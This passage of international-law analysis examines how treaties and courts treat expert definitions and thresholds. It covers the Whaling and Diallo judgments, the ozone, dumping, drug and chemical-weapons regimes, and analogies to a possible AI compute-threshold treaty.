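The International Court of Justice's March 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* is the best test of these rules in a dispute over a scientific term. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" but does not define the phrase. After a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan issued permits for research programmes. The case concerned one of these, JARPA II, which began in 2005 and planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia argued that JARPA II was not research within the meaning of the convention, and New Zealand intervened, broadly in support.

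Australia first asked the Court to adopt a definition of scientific research from its expert witness, Marc Mangel. He proposed four criteria: clear and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no adverse effect on whale stocks. The criterion of appropriate methods meant that researchers would kill whales only if no other method could meet their objectives. Japan replied that an expert's views cannot determine what a treaty means, and the judges agreed on this point. They noted that the scientists on both sides thought lethal methods could have a place in research, but held that the witnesses' conclusions as scientists "must be distinguished from the interpretation of the Convention". The convention had its own procedure for reviewing permits, even if peer review was common among scientists. The Court declined to make the four criteria a legal test and did not offer its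 own definition.

Australia's other argument relied on resolutions and guidelines from the International Whaling Commission, where every party has a seat, and its Scientific Committee. These addressed when researchers should use non-lethal methods, and Australia claimed that they were subsequent agreements or subsequent practice under Article 31(3). The Court rejected this for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not show that the parties had agreed. Others, including one from 1986, had passed by consensus, but these only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible and did not require them to use such methods whenever feasible.

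The second reason is that consensus makes a text relevant to interpretation, but only for what the text contains. If a conference on AI agreed by consensus that parties should "consider" a panel's threshold, a government would have accepted only a duty to consider it.

Two judges' opinions differ somewhat in emphasis. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* observes that most of the resolutions on research permits had attracted negative votes and so could not be evidence of agreement. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* takes a broader view, that where all the parties to a treaty sit in a body, its resolutions form part of their subsequent practice and can help with interpretation. It also notes that the Whaling Commission can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority. The two views are compatible if a resolution's value depends on how many parties supported it and what they supported.

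Japan won the argument about the resolutions but lost the case by twelve votes to four. The International Court of Justice held that a government's own opinion could not settle whether its whaling was for research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and they expected Japan to justify them. Japan had caught no humpbacks, very few fin whales and, in all but one season, fewer minke whales than planned, yet it had not revised its aims or methods. It could not fully explain how it had arrived at a sample of 850 minke whales. The evidence also suggested that its planners had paid little attention to using non-lethal methods more widely.

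The non-binding recommendations mattered to this last point. The Court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission and its Scientific Committee, and so should give "due regard" to recommendations that called for an assessment of non-lethal alternatives. Japan accepted that it had to consider them. The judges found little analysis to show that it had done so, and this counted against the claim that the programme was designed for research. They did not hold that Japan had breached the duty to cooperate itself, and they found, by thirteen votes to three, that it had met its obligation to submit the proposal for scientific review.

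A similar duty for AI would require a party to read a panel's recommendation, examine the evidence and be able to explain why it disagreed, but the party could then keep its own threshold. The duty in the whaling case came from membership of a treaty with a commission and a scientific committee. No state has joined anything comparable for frontier AI, so for now a government that refused to read the UN Panel's reports would not breach such a duty.

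Even the judgment bound only the parties to the case, as the Whaling Commission recalled in its *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014). The Commission also called the judgment "a highly authoritative guide" to how the convention should be interpreted. In 2015 Japan changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living marine resources, and in 2019 it left the convention. A state that dislikes how others interpret a treaty can usually leave after giving notice, and it will then have no obligations under the treaty.

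### The weight of an expert committee's reading

Courts sometimes defer to expert bodies even when they don't have to. In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case Guinea had brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the 1996 expulsion of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to expel a foreigner only by a decision "reached in accordance with law". The Court held that such a decision must comply with national law and must not be arbitrary, and it found support for this in the work of the Human Rights Committee. It said that it was in no way obliged to follow the committee's interpretation but should give it "great weight", because states had set up the committee specifically to supervise the Covenant, the committee had built up a large body of decisions, and consistency was valuable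 both to governments and to the people whose rights were at stake.

Eleven years later the Court disagreed with a similar committee. In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, told Qataris to leave and barred others from entering. Qatar argued that this was racial discrimination under a 1965 convention that covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The committee of experts that monitors the convention had said in a 2004 recommendation that some differences in treatment based on citizenship could count as discrimination, and in 2019 it allowed a complaint by Qatar to proceed. In 2021 the Court decided, by eleven votes to six, that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. The majority reasoned that people have their origin from birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change. The convention also excludes distinctions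 between citizens and non-citizens. The judges carefully considered the committee's position but reached a different answer under the usual rules of interpretation, so they had no jurisdiction over Qatar's claim.

The two judgments can be reconciled. In Diallo, the Court thought the committee's reading fitted the text, and the committee's view strengthened a conclusion the judges could have reached without it. In the Qatar case, the Court thought the text supported the opposite reading. "Great weight" therefore seems to mean that an expert reading can decide the question when the text is open, but will not displace a meaning the Court finds clear. Critics can fairly complain that this leaves much to the judges, since six of them did not find the answer in the Qatar case so clear. But under both judgments, the experts' reading was not binding.

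The UN's AI Panel could not claim even this degree of deference. States did not create it to supervise a treaty, its members have not decided any disputes, and most of them are not lawyers. If a court had to interpret "frontier AI", it would probably use the Panel's reports as evidence of how specialists understand the term and what particular models can do. It would have less reason to rely on them as evidence of what the parties had agreed.

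### What the climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the Court gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. The opinion, published by the United Nations, shows two ways science can affect a state's existing obligations. It is not binding, as China Daily noted, but governments and national courts take the Court's reading of the law seriously.

The Court first compared two definitions of "climate change". The definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, includes change from natural causes. The definition in the UN's 1992 climate convention covers only change that people cause, directly or indirectly, by altering the atmosphere. The Court found the two consistent for the purposes of its opinion, so it did not have to choose between them. It did not suggest that the IPCC's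 definition had replaced the treaty's. If a state's obligations had depended on the difference, the definition the parties had agreed to would have applied.

The first effect of science came through the parties' decisions. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2018 the IPCC reported that warming of 1.5°C was not safe for most nations. The report did not change the treaty, but at Glasgow in 2021 the parties recognised that the impacts would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. They repeated this in 2023. Citing the International Law Commission's work on Conclusion 11, the Court held that these decisions expressed agreement in substance and were therefore subsequent agreements. On this basis it considered 1.5°C to be the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal".

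This affected what each party had to do. The Paris Agreement leaves governments to write their own climate plans, and some had argued that the content was entirely up to them. The Court concluded that their discretion is limited, because each plan must reflect the party's highest possible ambition and all the plans together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* (2025), from the Canadian think tank IISD, calls the target "legally binding", which is a little too simple. The Court described the goal as one for the parties as a whole and used it to interpret their individual duties, so a country does not automatically break the law when global warming passes 1.5°C.

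The Glasgow decision is arguably weak evidence of an agreed interpretation, because it mostly repeated the treaty's own words about pursuing efforts, and many delegates probably did not think they were settling what those words meant. That should worry any government that treats conference decisions as harmless because they are not binding, since its delegates may help settle a treaty's meaning without intending to. If a conference on AI endorsed a panel's threshold by consensus, a party that privately disagreed would be wise to put its disagreement on the record that day.

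The second effect does not require a conference decision. Under customary law, states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. They must use the means at their disposal, but the occurrence of harm does not by itself breach the duty. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, scientific information helps to establish how probable and how serious a harm is, and new knowledge can make the standard more demanding. The standard is higher for all states where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. States must also seek out the information they need, as far as they are able. They may not wait for certainty, because a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" is not being diligent.

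An expert report can therefore matter a great deal to a government that never accepted it. Suppose the AI treaty also required each party to take appropriate measures against serious harm from systems developed on its territory. The panel reports that models above 10²⁵ FLOP have helped novices make pathogens, and explains how evaluators established this. One party rejects the threshold and does nothing about the evidence, and a model from one of its companies later contributes to an outbreak abroad. The threshold was never binding on that party, but it would still have to explain why it ignored a specific warning. A party that had read the same report, tested its companies' models and concluded that a different threshold was safer would have a much stronger defense.

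The strength of the evidence would matter too. The Court relied on the IPCC mainly because the governments and organisations in the proceedings agreed that its reports were the best available science. The IPCC has been working for more than 30 years, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI Panel is much newer and its reports don't need government approval, so a state could more plausibly answer its evidence with a rival assessment. This may become less plausible if the Panel's findings hold up.

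The diligence rule in the opinion is also about the environment. The Court relied on a long record of treaties, declarations and practice to find that states had a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. No such record exists for AI. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the Court applied the principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers might extend this principle to a dangerous AI system, but a government would have good grounds to contest how far the duty went. A treaty with an express duty of diligence would remove much of that doubt.

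### Declaring an interpretation in advance

A state that expects a dispute can try to protect itself when it ratifies by making an interpretative declaration, a statement of how it understands all or part of the treaty. In its 2011 guide on reservations to treaties, the International Law Commission explained that such a declaration does not change the state's obligations. Interpreters may consider it, alongside other material, as evidence of what one party took the words to mean.

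In the testing treaty, which does not define "frontier AI", a state could declare on ratification that it understands the term to mean models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The declaration would show that the state did not share any understanding based on a lower figure, and it would make it harder for others to claim later that the state's silence had meant acceptance. But it would not bind the other parties. Under the Commission's guide, their silence does not in itself amount to approval, so the state could not later claim on that basis alone that they had accepted 10²⁶. If all the other parties did approve the declaration, it could become an agreement on interpretation.

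The declaration also cannot contradict the treaty. If the text sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and the state declares that it "interprets" this as 10²⁶, the state is trying to change its obligation, so the statement is a reservation whatever the state calls it. A state may make a reservation only if the treaty does not prohibit it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When Switzerland ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, it attached an "interpretative declaration" on the right to a fair trial. In the Belilos case in 1988, the European Court of Human Rights treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full obligation.

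## Treaties in which states agree in advance to be bound

The default rule does not protect a government that has agreed in a treaty to be bound by later definitions or figures. It consented to the procedure when it ratified the treaty, so it may have to obey a definition or figure it voted against, unless the treaty allows an exception or the government withdraws.

How much control a government gives up depends on who may propose a change, who votes, what majority they need, how long a dissenting party has to object and what it can do if it loses.

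### The London Convention's rolling reference

The 1972 *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (the London Convention) prohibits parties from dumping at sea anything listed in its Annex I. The original list included high-level radioactive waste, but the negotiators left the definition of "high-level" to "the competent international body in this field, at present the International Atomic Energy Agency" (IAEA). This is a rolling reference, a clause that adopts whatever definition an outside body currently gives. If the negotiators had cited a particular IAEA document by its date, the definition would have stayed the same until the parties amended the treaty.

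The IAEA had defined high-level radioactive waste before the convention entered into force in August 1975. The IAEA's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1975) classified waste containing long-lived alpha emitters, for example, as high-level if it exceeded 10 curies (a unit of radioactivity) per tonne. The IAEA calculated safe levels using a model in which ships dumped 100,000 tonnes a year at any one site. Dumping twice as much waste of the same concentration would put twice as much radioactivity into the water, so the limit depended partly on an assumption about what governments would do.

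The IAEA called this definition provisional and promised to review it periodically. It submitted a significantly different version in 1978, and *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994) dates the latest revision to 1986. The revisions reflected better knowledge of how radioactive substances move through the sea and new criteria for radiation protection.

The clause gave the parties no vote on any of this and no deadline for objecting. A government that disliked a revision could lobby the IAEA, persuade two-thirds of the parties at a meeting to amend the annex, or leave the convention on six months' notice. The parties seem to have wanted more of a say. According to the IAEA, they "accepted for implementation" the 1978 version at their fourth meeting, which the clause did not require.

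The negotiators gave the IAEA much less power over lower-level radioactive waste. When parties issued permits to dump it, they only had to take full account of the IAEA's recommendations, so a government could consider the advice and still decide differently.

Even the binding definition did not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union became a party in 1976 but kept dumping radioactive waste of every level without telling the other parties. In 1981 it sank a submarine with nuclear fuel still in its two reactors.

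### Adding the parties' approval

By the early 1980s, many parties wanted to stop dumping radioactive waste altogether. In 1985 an expert panel found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of this waste. The parties then set up a new panel to examine the political, legal, economic and social questions as well, and in November 1993 they voted to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste. The Independent reported that 37 states voted in favour, while Belgium, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom abstained.

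Parties that accepted the ban no longer needed a definition of high-level waste, but they did need a much lower limit. Nearly everything is slightly radioactive, including sewage sludge and mud dredged from harbours, so a literal ban would have stopped almost all dumping. The *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention* (1993) therefore exempted materials whose radioactivity was too low to matter, "as defined by the IAEA and adopted by the Contracting Parties".

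Under the last six words, the IAEA could still work out a figure, but the figure would have no effect until the parties adopted it. The parties had first asked for exempt levels in 1976 and asked again in 1985. In 1997 the IAEA asked them to clarify what they wanted, according to the IAEA's *Application of radiological exclusion and exemption principles to sea disposal* (1999). The IAEA gave its advice in 1999, and the parties adopted it that year, according to the IAEA's *Determining the Suitability of Materials for Disposal at Sea* (2003). The London Convention's *Report of the Twenty-First Consultative Meeting* (1999) includes the resulting guidelines in an annex.

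Adoption was quick, so the need for approval explains little of the 23-year wait. The experts first had to distinguish radiation that regulators cannot control, such as that from natural elements in rock, from radiation that they could control but that is too slight to be worth regulating. In 2015 the parties agreed on more specific thresholds, using a method that the IAEA had extended to protect marine plants and animals as well as people.

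The 1993 ban took effect by tacit acceptance. Under this procedure, set out in Article XV of the convention, two-thirds of the parties present can change the annexes, and the change binds each party after 100 days unless that party first declares that it cannot accept the change. The parties adopted the ban on 12 November 1993, so the deadline for objecting was 20 February 1994. According to i-law, a legal database, Russia declared on 18 February that it did not accept the change.

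The old annexes and the IAEA's definition therefore still applied to Russia, as Sjoblom and Linsley explain. McCullagh concluded in a law article that Russia could still lawfully dump low-level waste. The ban bound the other four states that had abstained, because they did not opt out. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that Russia had accepted the ban too.

### A scientific finding followed by a vote

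The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* sorts drugs such as LSD and amphetamines into four schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. Any party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of adding a drug by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO then assesses whether the drug causes dependence or harms like those of drugs already listed, whether its abuse is or is likely to become a public health and social problem, and how useful it is as a medicine. Under Article 2, these assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters".

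The decision to control the drug belongs to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Commission also considers economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and it can add a drug to a schedule only if two-thirds of its members, or 36 states, vote in favour. Suppose WHO finds that a cheap sedative causes dependence and recommends controls. A delegate cannot properly argue that WHO has the pharmacology wrong, but can argue that the controls would keep the drug out of rural clinics that have no alternative. This is close to the distinction between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The distinction is hard to enforce because a delegate who doubts the pharmacology can vote no and give the effect on clinics as the reason.

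The decision takes effect for every party, including the many without a seat on the Commission, 180 days after the UN sends notice of it. Within that time, a party may declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly added drug. It must give its reasons and still apply a minimum set of controls, including licences for manufacture and trade. A party can also ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council can confirm, alter or reverse it.

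The same Commission also makes decisions under an older treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which covers heroin, cocaine and cannabis. Under that treaty it needs only a simple majority of those voting, and parties have no comparable partial exemption. In December 2020 it voted on WHO recommendations about cannabis that were nearly two years old. It removed cannabis from Schedule IV, the 1961 treaty's list of especially dangerous drugs, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so most of the controls remained.

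WHO had also proposed a measurable threshold, under which preparations made mainly of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, would fall outside international control if they contained no more than 0.2 per cent THC, the intoxicating compound. The Commission rejected this by 43 votes to 6, with four abstentions. The experts' figure therefore had no legal effect, although it came from the same review as the recommendation the Commission had accepted.

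The 25 states that lost the first vote gave up little, because the 1961 treaty allows any party to keep stricter rules at home. A decision to tighten controls is harder on the losing states, which may have to change their own laws. This is a good reason to require a larger majority for tightening a rule than for loosening it.

### Changing figures under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires parties to reduce and then end their production and use of certain chemicals. The negotiators expected the science to change, so in Article 2(9) they allowed the parties to make "adjustments" to the reductions and dates without a new round of ratification.

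Panels of experts review the evidence at least every four years. A party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Originally, the states in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers great influence. The 1990 London amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries with special terms under Article 5 and among all other parties.

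Suppose 100 of these developing countries and 50 other parties vote. If all 100 developing countries say yes and all the others say no, the proposal has two-thirds of the votes but fails because it has no majority among the other parties. If 80 developing countries and 26 others say yes, it passes by 106 votes to 44.

The 44 opponents would have no right to opt out. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that such decisions "shall be binding on all Parties" and normally enter into force six months after the official notice. For example, the parties agreed one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). A party that objects can withdraw from the Protocol, but only after four years of obligations and with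 a year's notice.

So far the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted, which gives it a reason to bargain.

The parties can also adjust a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. This is a scientific estimate of the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a once-common refrigerant. The early limits on CFCs applied to a whole group of chemicals, weighted by these estimates. CFC-115 has a value of 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes of it counted as 600. If the parties had corrected the value to 0.4, the same amount would have counted as 400, and a country's producers would have been allowed to make more CFC-115 for each tonne of CFC-11 they gave up.

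An adjustment cannot bring a new chemical under control. That requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added methyl bromide, a pesticide, by amendment in 1992, and in 1997 they adjusted the rules so that developed countries had to stop producing and using it by 2005, apart from exempted uses. A state that had not ratified the 1992 amendment was not bound by the new date. The parties used another amendment in 2016 to extend the Protocol to HFCs, gases that warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

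The negotiators evidently thought that a state which had agreed to phase out a chemical could accept a new timetable set by a majority, but that extending the treaty to another industry required the state's consent again. The distinction is sensible, though a new timetable can cost a company as much as adding a chemical to the list.

### Silence under the Stockholm Convention

The 2001 Stockholm Convention deals with persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals such as DDT that last for years, travel long distances and build up in animals and people. The scientific criteria in its Annex D are unusually precise. A chemical can count as persistent if half of it takes more than two months to break down in water, or more than six months in soil. Evidence that it builds up in living things includes a concentration in fish or other aquatic animals more than 5,000 times that of the surrounding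 water. The negotiators also allowed other kinds of evidence, so a chemical just below one of these figures is not automatically excluded.

Any party can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 experts designated by governments checks it against the criteria, assesses the risk, considers what controls would achieve and cost, and makes a recommendation. The conference of the parties then decides whether to list the chemical, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority of those voting.

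Each party has one year from the official notice to declare that it cannot accept the listing. If it stays silent, the listing binds it. Under the International Law Commission's default rule, by contrast, silence towards an expert body does not count as acceptance. The difference is reasonable, because every government knew when it joined the convention what its silence would mean. A government with a small environment ministry might still miss the deadline, but a year is fairly generous.

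A state can also declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. Australia, China and India are among the parties that made this declaration. In 2015 India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and the conference held its first vote on a listing. India lost by 94 votes to 2, with eight abstentions, but the listing did not bind it because of its declaration.

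A large majority can list a new chemical under the existing definition, but changing the criteria in Annex D that make up that definition requires consensus, so any party can block it. Once adopted, a change applies to all parties from a date that the conference sets, with no right to opt out.

### Food standards that gain force through trade law

An expert standard can also gain legal effect when states refer to it in another treaty. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization set up in the 1960s, writes international food standards. Independent scientists advise it, and its member governments adopt the standards, by majority vote if they cannot reach consensus. The standards are voluntary, so a country that ignores one does not break Codex's own rules.

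The Codex standards began to matter much more in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was created. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires members to base their measures on international standards where these exist, and for food it names the Codex standards. A measure that conforms to a standard is presumed legal. A member may adopt a stricter measure only with a scientific justification.

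That July, Codex members adopted standards for growth hormones in cattle by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known in the WTO, opposed the standards and kept its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Canada and the United States brought a WTO complaint, known as EC–Hormones. The panel of judges that first heard the case held that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it conforms to that standard. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading because it would have turned voluntary standards into binding ones. It did not believe states had accepted such an obligation without saying so clearly.

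The EC still lost, because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. Its studies dealt mainly with the general dangers of hormones, not with the residues left in meat when farmers use hormones to promote growth. The EC kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year. The Codex vote had not obliged the EC to admit the beef, but it had made the ban much harder to defend.

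Peru brought the other leading case, EC–Sardines. A 1989 European regulation allowed companies to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. Under a 1978 Codex standard, companies could also sell related species as sardines if they added a country, region, species or common name, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

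The EC argued that a standard counted only if it had been adopted by consensus. In 2002 the Appellate Body disagreed, and it also held that the duty covered regulations already in force when the WTO began. It found that the European regulation contradicted the standard, and that Peru had shown the standard would protect European consumers from confusion. The EC then changed its regulation. Governments had adopted the sardine standard 17 years before the WTO existed, when much less depended on it, and later gave it new legal consequences by ratifying another treaty.

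The procedures leave dissenting states in very different positions.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides, and by what majority | When it takes effect | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level waste, original London rule | IAEA | IAEA; no vote by the parties | When the IAEA revises the definition | Leave the convention |
| Adding a psychotropic drug | A party or WHO | Commission of 53 states; two-thirds of members | 180 days after notice | Partial exemption, or ask for a review |
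| Montreal adjustment | A party | All parties; two-thirds, plus a majority in each group of countries | Usually six months after notice | Leave the Protocol |
| Stockholm listing | A party, with advice from the committee | All parties; three-quarters | One year after notice | Object within the year, or declare on joining that new listings need ratification |
| Codex standard in WTO law | Codex committees | Codex members; simple majority | On adoption, though it may matter only when another WTO member complains | Justify the departure, or accept retaliation |

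### Objections to consenting in advance

Neither the government that accepts one of these procedures nor the parliament that approves the treaty can know exactly what the state will have to do in ten years. A later government may have to carry out a decision that voters never expected.

This loss of control has limits. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change dates and quantities by majority, but they cannot add a chemical that way. Under the Stockholm Convention, a state can keep the right to approve each listing separately. Insisting on fresh consent every time also has a drawback. The IAEA replaced its first definition of high-level waste within four years. If the 1972 treaty had contained that definition's figures, each state would have had to decide separately whether to accept the new ones.

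However, the states that opt out may be those whose conduct matters most. Sjoblom and Linsley report that Russia had illicitly dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan only weeks before the 1993 vote, and Russia was the party that opted out. The Montreal Protocol does not let parties opt out of adjustments, yet almost every country has joined. Its success is partly due to companies developing substitutes for many of the chemicals and richer parties helping to pay developing countries' costs. A treaty without these advantages might lose more members if it offered no way to opt out.

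Critics also question the right of experts, or of a narrow majority, to make rules for people who did not choose them. In 2012 Codex members approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. A vote that close is weak evidence that the limits are scientifically right, and a poor reason for a government to override its own public's objections. Supporters of majority decisions can answer that governments chose the procedure, that scientists had assessed the drug before the vote, and that without majority voting a single country could block any standard that hurt its farmers.

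The objection is strongest against a simple majority or an outside body acting alone. It is weaker against the Montreal rule, because an adjustment cannot pass without substantial support from both developing countries and the rest. The wording that the London parties chose in 1993 also answers the objection well, since the experts work out the figure and governments take responsibility for adopting it. This approach is somewhat slower, and it protects the experts less from political bargaining than a rolling reference does.

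### An American court and the ozone treaty

National constitutions can set further limits. In many countries, only the legislature may make law, so a decision at an international meeting may bind the state but not be enforceable in its courts. This problem arose in the United States over methyl bromide.

Under Article 2H of the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for amounts the parties permitted for critical uses, such as treating some crops for which there was no good alternative. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for American critical uses in 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said governments should take available stocks into account and apply earlier criteria, which permitted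 new production only if stocks were insufficient.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the year's allowance. It also let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the Protocol, and therefore the parties' decisions under it.

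The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2006) wrote that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. He reasoned that if they were law, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or have allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court read the Act and the Protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment", which let it avoid deciding whether either arrangement would be unconstitutional.

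Randolph compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He wrote that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law. The Protocol contained no details about how to handle stocks, so in his view the decisions filled a gap and did not interpret an unclear term. He added that the other parties had not used the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

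The ruling concerned what American courts can enforce, and it could not release the United States from an international obligation. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The court's description of the decisions as political is more doubtful. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. Under Article 2H, new production for critical uses would have breached the ban without the parties' decision, so at least the limit of 7,659 tonnes had legal effect between states. It is less clear whether the conditions on stocks did, since the parties wrote only that each government "should" ensure they were met.

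Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed how narrow it was. He emphasized above all that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous words in the treaty. He cited an earlier case in which a court had used a later agreement to interpret a treaty on airlines' liability to passengers. A conference decision that defined an unclear treaty term might therefore carry more weight in an American court, though he did not say that such a decision would bind the court.

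Adjustments have a firmer legal basis in American law. In the Clean Air Act, Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments adopted by its parties, so it accepted some of their future decisions in advance. For methyl bromide, however, Congress barred the EPA from setting a phase-out schedule stricter than the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998. A stricter adjustment after that date would still bind the United States internationally, but the EPA would probably need a new law to impose it on American companies.

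## Expert definitions that states have disputed or left unadopted

Governments sometimes ask experts to define a treaty term and then do nothing with the definition. The treaty stays in force, each government keeps its own reading, and the disagreement can last for decades. How much this matters depends largely on whether another rule covers the disputed cases.

### Is fermentation "synthesis"?

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to declare factories that might be able to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations and inspects some of the sites. The treaty lists chemicals that need special monitoring in three schedules, and Schedule 1 carries the strictest controls.

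Most industrial chemicals are not on any of the treaty's schedules. OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016) quotes Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which still requires a party to declare any plant site that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Almost any identifiable carbon compound is a discrete organic chemical, including alcohol and the acid in vinegar.

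The negotiators fixed the tonnages but did not say which processes count towards them. They were thinking mainly of the ways states had made nerve and blister agents, according to OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), although companies were already making many chemicals with living organisms or enzymes. For example, a government must declare a factory that makes 300 tonnes of acetic acid a year from methanol. If another factory makes the same amount by feeding alcohol to bacteria, as vinegar makers do, its government must declare it only if fermentation counts as "synthesis".

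The phrase "produced by synthesis" can reasonably be read to include or exclude fermentation. The broad reading includes it because fermentation forms new molecules through chemical reactions, and inspectors care about what a site could make next, whatever process it uses now. The narrow reading excludes it because the drafters wrote "produced by synthesis", not just "produced", and industry has long distinguished synthetic from fermented alcohol. But "by synthesis" still limits the broad reading, because it excludes a factory that only extracts an existing substance, such as oil pressed from seeds.

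In December 1997 the parties' Conference decided that biological processes count as "production" for scheduled chemicals. It referred the question of unscheduled chemicals to the Scientific Advisory Board in November 1998.

### Nineteen years of the same advice

The Board consists of independent experts. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, set it up under Article VIII of the treaty so that he could give the parties specialised advice on science and technology. According to OPCW (2021), the parties protect the Board's independence by staying out of its exchange with the Director-General, apart from noting his response to its reports. This keeps diplomats from changing the Board's scientific advice, but it also lets the parties receive a recommendation without having to accept or reject it.

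The Board first advised in April 1999 that "produced by synthesis" should include biological processes, but the parties did not adopt this. OPCW records show that in 2012 the Director-General asked the Board and a working group to keep studying the question. That September, the Board said more generally that the phrase should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". In OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2013), the Director-General drew the parties' attention to this view, observed that "declaration practices vary greatly" and promised options for making them consistent. Working groups of the Board supported its reading in 2014 and 2015, and the Board repeated it in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018).

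By then the OPCW's staff had asked governments which plant sites they declared in practice. Only 32 of the 192 parties replied, and China, Germany and India, which all have large chemical industries, were not among them. According to OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017), 12 states said their general policy was to declare plant sites whatever the process, 17 said it was not, and three did not answer. Four of the 12 still excluded some production, such as alcoholic drinks. Governments also disagreed about what counted as a biological process, and some included extracting vegetable oil. Because practice was split, neither side can claim that the parties have tacitly agreed on its reading.

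The survey also showed why a government might accept the Board's chemistry and still reject its definition. States reported about 3,150 additional sites in total, of which 2,904 made food and drink for people. Without food, drink and biofuels, the total would be about 60. Hardly anyone disputed that fermentation makes chemicals, but whether declaring thousands of breweries would make anybody safer was a harder question. The Board's working group had foreseen this problem, and wrote in 2014 that exemptions for facilities such as breweries and biofuel plants might be scientifically justified.

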